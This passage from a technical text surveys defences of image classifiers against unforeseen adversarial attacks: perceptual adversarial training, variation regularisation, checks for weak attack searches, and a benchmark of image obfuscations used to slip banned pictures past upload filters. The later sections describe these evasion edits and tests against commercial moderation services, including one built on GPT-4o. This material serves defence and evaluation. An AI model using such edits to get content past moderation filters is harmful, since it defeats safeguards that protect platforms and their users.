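The Meta Noise Generator beats the first l-infinity network by 11.3 points. But training on a single attack with a thousand times more images, supplied by an image generator, reached the same UA2 and kept higher clean accuracy. PixMix also improved both UA2 and clean accuracy. Extra variety in the images may be as useful as extra attacks, although nobody has shown in these tests that the CIFAR-10 gains carry over to full-size photographs.

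### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of listing attacks, a defender can try to cover every change that people would consider small. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT) in 2020 for this purpose. It replaces the lp bound with a bound on LPIPS, the distance that compares the internal values of a trained network for two images:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ with LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

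A slight warp can change many pixel values by a large amount and still leave the image at a small LPIPS distance from the original, so a bound on LPIPS distance can include warps, colour shifts and small pixel changes. PAT assumes that the unseen attack stays within this bound and that LPIPS distance roughly matches how different two images look to people. Heavy snow or a pattern of coloured polygons may lie well outside the bound even when the object is easy to recognise.

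Kang and colleagues compared PAT with lp training for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. PAT did only slightly better against the unseen attacks, with a UA2 of 26.2 percent compared with 25.0 percent for the best lp network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 75.0 percent compared with 71.6 percent for the same lp network.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, question whether the attacks in earlier tests of PAT were really unforeseen, because the LPIPS bound already contained a large part of them. They define an attack as unforeseen only if it allows every change the training attack allows, and more. For example, l2 changes of length up to 1 are unforeseen for a network trained on l2 changes of length up to 0.5, but not the other way round.

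### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues also asked what a defender can prove about such a larger attack. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T the larger set available to the attacker. A network first turns an image into features h(x), then computes the label from them. The variation of the features measures how far apart the attacker can push them:

V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁ and x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

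T(x) is the set of images that the attacker can make from x. If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses under the two attacks, then:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the outputs change. The proof compares the worst image in S(x) with the worst image in T(x). Both belong to T(x), because T includes everything in S. Their features can therefore differ by no more than the maximum inside V, and their losses by no more than ρσ times that amount. Averaging over all images gives the bound.

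The defender can't calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that some increasing function of the variation under S puts an upper limit on the variation under T. They call it an expansion function, and it must approach zero as the variation under S does. If it exists, making the features more stable under the training attack also limits the damage from the unseen one.

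For a single linear feature h(x) = w·x, such a function is easy to find. Within an l2 bound r, the feature can vary by up to 2r‖w‖, so doubling r doubles the variation. Dai and colleagues proved that a linear function exists for linear features and lp attacks, provided that the features aren't vastly more sensitive to some directions than to others. But if S contains only the clean image, the variation under S is always zero and gives no information about the variation under T. A deep network's output might likewise stay the same under all small pixel changes and still change greatly under a warp.

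Dai and colleagues tested the assumption on 315 saved copies of ResNet-18 for each of two training attacks. For the lp attacks they tried, the variation under the larger attack always stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the line holds for other networks, and it doesn't cover fog or snow. They also warn that the bound can be very loose.

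Their training method, variation regularisation, adds the variation to the adversarial loss with a weight λ:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ × max over x′ and x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

PGD searches for the two images x′ and x″ at the same time. In most of the experiments, h was the network's final output before the conversion to probabilities. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, an image counts as correct only if the network also classifies it correctly under the training attack. The final column requires it to be classified correctly under l-infinity, l2, warping and recolouring attacks.

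| Training attack | λ | Clean | Training attack | Larger l2 attack | Warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 0.5 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| l2 0.5 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| l-infinity 8/255 | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| l-infinity 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The gain against warping is the most interesting result, because neither network trained on warps. With l2 training, accuracy against warping rose by almost 34 points, while clean accuracy fell by only about three. Clean accuracy fell by almost ten points with l-infinity training. Even then, an attacker who could choose among the attacks defeated the network on about seven images out of eight.

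In tests by Kang and colleagues, combining variation regularisation with PAT raised UA2 on ImageNet-100 from 26.2 to 29.5 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0 to 69.4 percent. The method is worth trying when the likely attacks are stronger versions of the training attack or mild warps. For fog, training on low-contrast images is safer than relying on an expansion function that may not exist.

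### When a weak search looks like robustness

The accuracy measured in this kind of test depends on how well the attack searches. When Kang and colleagues replaced PGD, a gradient-based search, with a randomised grid search that tried 1,000 settings per image, average measured accuracy rose from 7.2 to 74.1 percent. When a corruption has thousands of parameters, 1,000 trials cover almost none of the possible combinations. A tester who relied on the grid search would therefore have reported a vulnerable classifier as robust.

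Even gradient-based searches can differ widely in how much they lower accuracy. Dai and colleagues report that a PAT network's accuracy was 26.6 percent under one search and 9.8 percent under another, although both used the same LPIPS bound, which was only half the one used in training. With variation regularisation, the figures were 56.9 and 30.8 percent. The gap is still large, which suggests that a better search might lower the second figure further.

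DINOv2, the best network in the 2023 comparison, has a similar problem. Its accuracy under PGD with an l-infinity bound of 4/255 was 15.3 percent, which is unusually high for a network without adversarial training. Two of the searches from AutoAttack reduced this to zero, but only lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 38.9 to 33.8 percent. The PGD results were already suspicious, because DINOv2's accuracy barely fell when the bound grew from 2/255 to 8/255, from 16.7 to 14.4 percent, while the ResNet-50's fell from 46.8 to 23.9 percent. Since the optimised corruptions also use PGD, DINOv2's leading UA2 of 27.7 percent is probably too high as well. The adversarially trained ViT-base, at 25.8 percent, may well be more robust.

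Several checks can expose a weak search:

A test attack should use enough steps that adding more doesn't lower accuracy further. In the original ImageNet-UA experiments, networks were trained on attacks with 10 to 30 steps and tested on attacks with 200. Cutting the test attacks to 50 steps made little difference, which suggests that 200 were enough for those networks.

With restarts, the evaluator runs the search from several random starting points and counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly in every run. If each run has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a harmful setting, 20 runs have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. Restarts can matter even when the average score barely changes between runs. Kang and colleagues found that UA2 varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, but different images may have survived each time. If each run leaves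 10 percent of images correct but no image survives every run, accuracy over all the runs is zero.

A **black-box search** optimises the corruption against another network and applies the result to the one under test. As with pixel attacks, if this transferred attack does more harm than one optimised directly against the tested network, the direct search has failed. In one set of tests, the direct search passed this check. Attacks optimised against ResNet-50 itself reduced its average accuracy to 13.2 percent, while those optimised against three other networks left it between 37.0 and 43.2 percent. The transferred attacks still did more damage than random settings, so keeping a classifier's parameters secret gives only partial protection.

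**Grid search.** When a corruption has only a few settings, trying them all is more reliable than following a gradient. The loss may rise and fall several times as an image turns, so PGD can stop at a mildly harmful angle and miss a much worse one. Logan Engstrom and colleagues used brute-force search in 2017 to fool convolutional networks with just rotations and translations. For example, a tester could try every second degree from −30 to 30 and every shift of up to three pixels in each direction, which makes 31 × 7 × 7 = 1,519 versions of each image. A finer grid on a few hundred images will show whether the first one was too coarse. But ten settings with ten values each would make ten billion versions. For fog, a tester can try a fixed list of thicknesses and use PGD to shape the cloud at each one.

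**Errors on random noise.** The isoperimetric inequality can show that an attack has missed errors, without needing a better attack. Suppose a classifier errs on 1 percent of the noisy versions of an image at s = 0.1. Then at least half of the noisy versions must have an error within a distance of 0.23. If PGD starts from the noisy versions and finds no error within 0.5 for most of them, it has missed errors that exist.

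## Testing with edits a person could make to hide an image's content

A person who wants to get a banned picture past an upload filter may need only a few edits in an ordinary image editor, whereas optimising snow or fog against a classifier takes programming skill and a copy of that classifier or a similar one. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, by Florian Stimberg and colleagues at Google, tests classifiers on 22 such edits, or obfuscations. Classifiers may train on 19 of them, and an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under each of the other three. This is probably the fullest test that combines held-out edits with an attacker's choice among them.

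### The edits

The edits fall into five loose groups: colour changes, geometric changes, compositions with other pictures, overlays, and edits made by neural networks, such as restyling. Stimberg and colleagues report that these edits resemble ones people have used to get around Google's image filters. They released the edited images but withheld the program that makes them, to avoid helping attackers.

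To set the strength of each edit, the researchers searched for the settings that most worsened the performance of a large ResNet from the Big Transfer (BiT) family. They then looked at 50 edited images and accepted the settings only if at least 48 were still recognisable. With a sample this small, two failures would not be surprising even if a tenth of all the edited images were unreadable.

Strong edits can hide the difference between two breeds of dog, so the test uses the 16 everyday categories that Geirhos and colleagues used in their experiments with human participants. These categories cover 207 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

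The three held-out edits are a coloured pattern laid over the picture, an uneven loss of contrast, and an angled composition that places the picture inside another photograph. Stimberg and colleagues chose them because they combine ideas from the training edits and are among the hardest for several kinds of network. The angled composition, for example, combines two training edits, a change of perspective and a composition. The test therefore measures tolerance to new types of edit, but not to new families of edit.

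### How the score works

The score takes four steps:

1. Apply each of the three held-out edits to the image, which gives three altered versions.
2. For each version, take the classifier's probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and average them over the classes in each category.
3. Count the image as correct only if the right category has the highest average in all three versions.
4. Find the share of correct images in each category, then average the 16 shares.

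If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the edits, the result is:

worst-case accuracy = 1/16 × sum over categories k of P(f(c₁(x)) = f(c₂(x)) = f(c₃(x)) = k, given that x belongs to k)

Step 4 gives the categories equal weight, as Di Salvo and colleagues did with their balanced error for medical images. Because 109 of the 207 classes are dogs, a classifier that called every picture a dog would score almost 53 percent without equal weighting. Equal weighting lowers its score to 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

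Step 2 favours categories with few classes. Suppose a classifier gives the 109 dog breeds a total probability of 60 percent and gives 1 percent to "airliner", the only class in the airplane category. The dog breeds average 0.55 percent each, less than airliner's 1 percent, so the classifier's answer counts as "airplane".

### A ResNet-50 trained on 19 edits

Stimberg and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on equal numbers of clean and edited images, with the 19 training edits equally common. Its accuracy on those edits ranged from 80.6 to 93.7 percent. On the held-out edits, its accuracy was 36.1 percent for the pattern overlay, 22.1 percent for uneven contrast and 34.7 percent for the angled composition. Its worst-case accuracy was 5.4 percent, lower than it would have scored by giving every image the same label.

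If successes under the three edits were independent, the network would be right under all three on 0.361 × 0.221 × 0.347 of the images, or 2.8 percent. If it were also right under the other two edits on every image it classified correctly under uneven contrast, the score would be 22.1 percent. The measured score of 5.4 percent is closer to the first figure but almost twice as high, so the successes overlap more than they would by chance.

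One reason is probably that some photographs are easier to classify than others, such as those with a large object on a plain background. Another is that a network overuses a few labels when it can't recognise an image. The benchmark's breakdown by category shows this effect for another ResNet-50, trained only on clean photographs. The network labelled about 30 percent of all pictures with the pattern overlay as clocks, along with 14 percent of those with uneven contrast and 20 percent of the angled compositions. It therefore classified real clocks correctly 80 percent of the time under the pattern overlay, 51 percent under uneven contrast and 74 percent in the angled composition.

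For that network, multiplying the three overall accuracies gives 2.2 percent. Multiplying them within each category and then averaging gives 3.3 percent, more than half of which comes from clocks. The measured score was 4.7 percent. Differences between categories therefore explain a little under half of the excess over 2.2 percent, and differences between images of the same category must explain the rest.

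Networks generalise better to a typical edit than to the three held-out edits. Stimberg and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on 18 of the 19 training edits and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each edit. Averaged over the 19 edits, accuracy was about 31 percent for a network trained only on clean images, 57 percent for one trained on the other 18 edits, and 87 percent for one trained on all 19. Training on other edits gave nearly half the benefit of training on the test edit itself. Accuracy on the edit left out of training ranged from 19.5 percent for an overlay of repeated icons to 85.6 percent for an edit that inverts the colours in stripes.

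### Networks that never trained on the edits

Many networks did far better without training on any of the edits. The table shows accuracy in percent. ViT-B8 is a vision transformer, and CLIP ViT-L14 is the largest CLIP network in the test.

| Network | Trained on the 19 edits | Pattern overlay | Uneven contrast | Angled composition | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 10.7 | 11.0 | 29.8 | 1.5 |
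| ResNet-50 | Yes | 36.1 | 22.1 | 34.7 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-200 | Yes | 48.4 | 19.5 | 37.9 | 6.6 |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | No | 64.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 22.7 |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | No | 82.8 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 53.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | No | 76.8 | 70.6 | 82.2 | 55.5 |
| ViT-B8 | No | 86.6 | 89.3 | 71.5 | 61.9 |

These networks differ from ResNet-50 in training data, design and size, but the benchmark allows a few comparisons in which mainly one of these varies.

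**Data.** The BiT networks come in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The extra data raised worst-case accuracy from 8.9 to 22.7 percent for the largest network, but only from 8.3 to 10.6 percent for the smallest. ConvNeXt-Base scored slightly lower with extra data, at 40.2 percent compared with 42.2 without it. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 scored only 6.2 percent, so even CLIP's huge web collection is not enough on its own.

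ConvNeXt-Tiny is about as large as ResNet-50 and was trained only on ImageNet, yet it scored 23.5 percent, while the two public versions of ResNet-50 scored just under 5 percent. Both are convolutional, so a network doesn't need to be a transformer to do better than ResNet-50. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that dividing the image into patches in the first layer, as ConvNeXt and vision transformers do, may help. However, ConvNeXt also has a newer training recipe, which may explain some of the difference.

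The number in a transformer's name is the width of its patches in pixels. Worst-case accuracy was 14.4 percent for ViT-B32, 42.9 percent for ViT-B16 and 61.9 percent for ViT-B8. These networks have about the same number of parameters, but smaller patches mean more patches per image and much more computation. ViT-L16 has more than three times as many parameters as ViT-B16 but scored only 50.6 percent, so smaller patches appear to have helped more than extra parameters.

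The benchmark results don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the lead over ResNet-50. The search for damaging settings also used a BiT ResNet, so the edits may be harder for ResNets than for transformers, which have a different design.

CLIP did best on the angled composition, perhaps because its web training data included similar pictures, as Stimberg and colleagues suggest. Its overall score depends heavily on how the categories are weighted. Without equal weights, its worst-case accuracy falls from 55.5 to 28.8 percent, and its accuracy on clean images from 88.0 to 56.6 percent. Stimberg and colleagues think CLIP is probably weak on one of the largest categories. The averaging in step 2 could cause this weakness if CLIP spreads its probability thinly over many classes, because the dog category has the most classes to average over.

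Training on the edits can help a strong network too. Stimberg and colleagues trained a ViT-B16 themselves, and adding the 19 edits raised its worst-case accuracy from 30.7 to 57.7 percent. Adding them to ResNet-50's training raised its worst-case accuracy only from 3.4 to 7.4 percent. But the transformer's training also included MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment augmentation, while ResNet-50's included only random cropping and colour changes. The larger gain could therefore be due to the transformer itself or to the augmentation. Training ResNet-50 with the transformer's recipe would show which one is responsible.

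### MixUp, CutMix and AugMix

MixUp blends two training photographs pixel by pixel, using a random weight λ between 0 and 1:

x_mix = λ × x₁ + (1 − λ) × x₂

loss = λ × ℓ(f(x_mix), y₁) + (1 − λ) × ℓ(f(x_mix), y₂)

If the first photograph shows a dog, the second shows a car, and λ is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 70 percent and "car" 30 percent. CutMix pastes a rectangle from the second photograph into the first and uses the same loss, with λ equal to the fraction of the resulting image's area that comes from the first.

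Stimberg and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on clean photographs with each augmentation method. The table shows accuracy in percent. They used different training software than was used for the ResNet-50 results in the previous table, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

| Augmentation | Pattern overlay | Uneven contrast | Angled composition | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 2.0 |
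| AugMix | 12.7 | 21.1 | 52.1 | 4.6 |
| RandAugment | 14.1 | 13.7 | 50.7 | 5.0 |
| CutMix | 11.0 | 14.2 | 60.9 | 5.1 |
| MixUp | 29.6 | 22.5 | 61.4 | 8.7 |

AugMix, one of the strongest methods on ImageNet-C, helped with uneven contrast but not with the angled composition, probably because it blends a photograph only with altered copies of itself. The network is therefore never trained to recognise an object beside or beneath something from another picture. MixUp and CutMix were the only methods that improved accuracy on all three edits.

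MixUp on clean photographs did slightly better than training on all 19 edits without it, which gave 7.4 percent with the same software. But a blend of two photographs looks much like a transparent overlay, so the pattern overlay is not entirely new to a network trained with MixUp. The results on the other edits fit this explanation. MixUp raised accuracy from 56.0 to 88.3 percent on pictures overlaid with another photograph, and from 11.8 to 61.5 percent on pictures overlaid with text. CutMix was the best method for pictures placed inside another photograph, raising accuracy from 63.7 to 80.4 percent.

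MixUp can also lower accuracy. One of the training edits adds small patches that other researchers had optimised to mislead classifiers. Accuracy on images with these patches fell from 68.3 percent without augmentation to 22.7 percent with MixUp, so an operator who expects such patches should test for them separately.

### Adding edits one at a time

A filter's operator can add new edits to the training set as attackers start using them. To measure how much each addition helps, Stimberg and colleagues first ranked the 19 edits by how much training on each one alone improved average accuracy across all 19. They then added the edits to ResNet-50's training set in that order.

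Training on the first nine edits raised worst-case accuracy from 1.5 to 4.7 percent. After that it stayed between 4.0 and 5.8 percent, and it was 4.5 percent with all 19. Most of the progress came in jumps when a new edit resembled a held-out one. For example, the first edit, which shifts lines of pixels sideways or up and down, raised accuracy on the pattern overlay from 10.4 to 23.0 percent. Unrelated edits may help little. After the network had trained on 14 other edits, its accuracy on the overlay of repeated icons was only 21.4 percent, and it rose to 89.1 percent once the network trained on that overlay too.

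Adding edits to the training data did not reduce accuracy on clean images, so an operator loses little by training on every known edit. The network also improved on eight other versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-C, though the gains were generally small. The large gains on ImageNet-C were mostly on high-severity noise.

### Methods that brought no improvement

Domain-generalisation algorithms use differences between groups of training images to find features that also work for new groups. Here each edit forms a group. Stimberg and colleagues tried four algorithms with ResNet-50 and all 19 training edits:

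- **Invariant risk minimisation** looks for features on which the same final classifier works best for every edit.
- **DeepCORAL** makes the covariances of the features similar from one edit to another.
- **Domain-adversarial training** (DANN) trains the features so that a second network can't identify the edit.
- **Just Train Twice** (JTT) trains a first network, then gives more weight to the images it got wrong when training a second. It doesn't need to know which edit each image has.

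The four algorithms had worst-case accuracies of 5.4, 5.3, 5.1 and 4.7 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for ordinary training. DANN did better than ordinary training on the pattern overlay (39.4 percent against 36.1) but worse on uneven contrast (18.4 against 22.1). The first three algorithms make the features more alike across the training edits, but this doesn't control how the features change under an edit not used in training.

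Adversarial training with an l-infinity bound of 4/255 lowered worst-case accuracy from 3.4 to 1.5 percent for ResNet-50 trained on clean images, and from 7.4 to 4.6 percent for the version trained on the edits. Most of the loss was on the angled composition, where the accuracy of the version trained on the edits fell from 56.4 to 36.5 percent. Adversarial training improved accuracy on some of the other edits when the network had not trained on them. For example, accuracy on a wavy distortion with a colour shift rose from 44.1 to 73.7 percent.

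Stimberg and colleagues contrast this with the gains that Kireev and colleagues found on common corruptions. The two results may not conflict, because Kireev and colleagues used much smaller bounds, which might also do less harm here. Training on the edits gave no protection against lp-bounded attacks, so a filter that faces both kinds of attack needs a separate defence for each.

### What a real attacker could add

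The benchmark's attacker has only three fixed versions of each picture, while a real attacker can combine edits, adjust them to suit the picture, and try again after a failure. ViT-B8's accuracy is therefore at most 61.9 percent against someone who can use these three edits and others.

Unreadable images also lower the score. If people can't recognise 4 percent of the images under each held-out edit, up to 12 percent of the photographs have at least one unreadable version. Stimberg and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on the full test, but they estimated the achievable accuracy by counting an edited image as correct if either ViT-B8 or CLIP ViT-L14 labelled it correctly. This gave a worst-case accuracy of 80.4 percent. No classifier could use this rule, since it requires knowing which network is right, but the result suggests that at least 80 percent is achievable.

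A filter can catch more edited pictures by flagging an image whenever the banned category is among the classifier's most likely answers. Counting the top five answers instead of only the first raises CLIP ViT-L14's worst-case accuracy from 55.5 to 87.6 percent. But every picture then triggers five of the 16 categories, and at least four of those are wrong if the picture shows only one category. This might suit a filter that sends suspicious uploads to human reviewers, but not one that deletes them automatically.

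ImageNet photographs usually have one main object and one label, unlike much of the content that real filters have to judge. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial moderation services with seven simple image transformations. It found that low or moderate transformation strengths changed many decisions by OpenAI's service, which is described as built on GPT-4o. Changed decisions don't measure worst-case accuracy, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show whether newer models that combine images and text would beat ViT-B8 on the benchmark.

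An operator can make the test more realistic by giving testers harmless stand-ins for banned pictures and letting them edit freely while seeing the filter's decisions. Other people should check that the content is still recognisable after each successful edit. Recording the number of attempts before the first success would show how much effort an attacker needs to get past the filter, which a fixed set of edited images can't measure.
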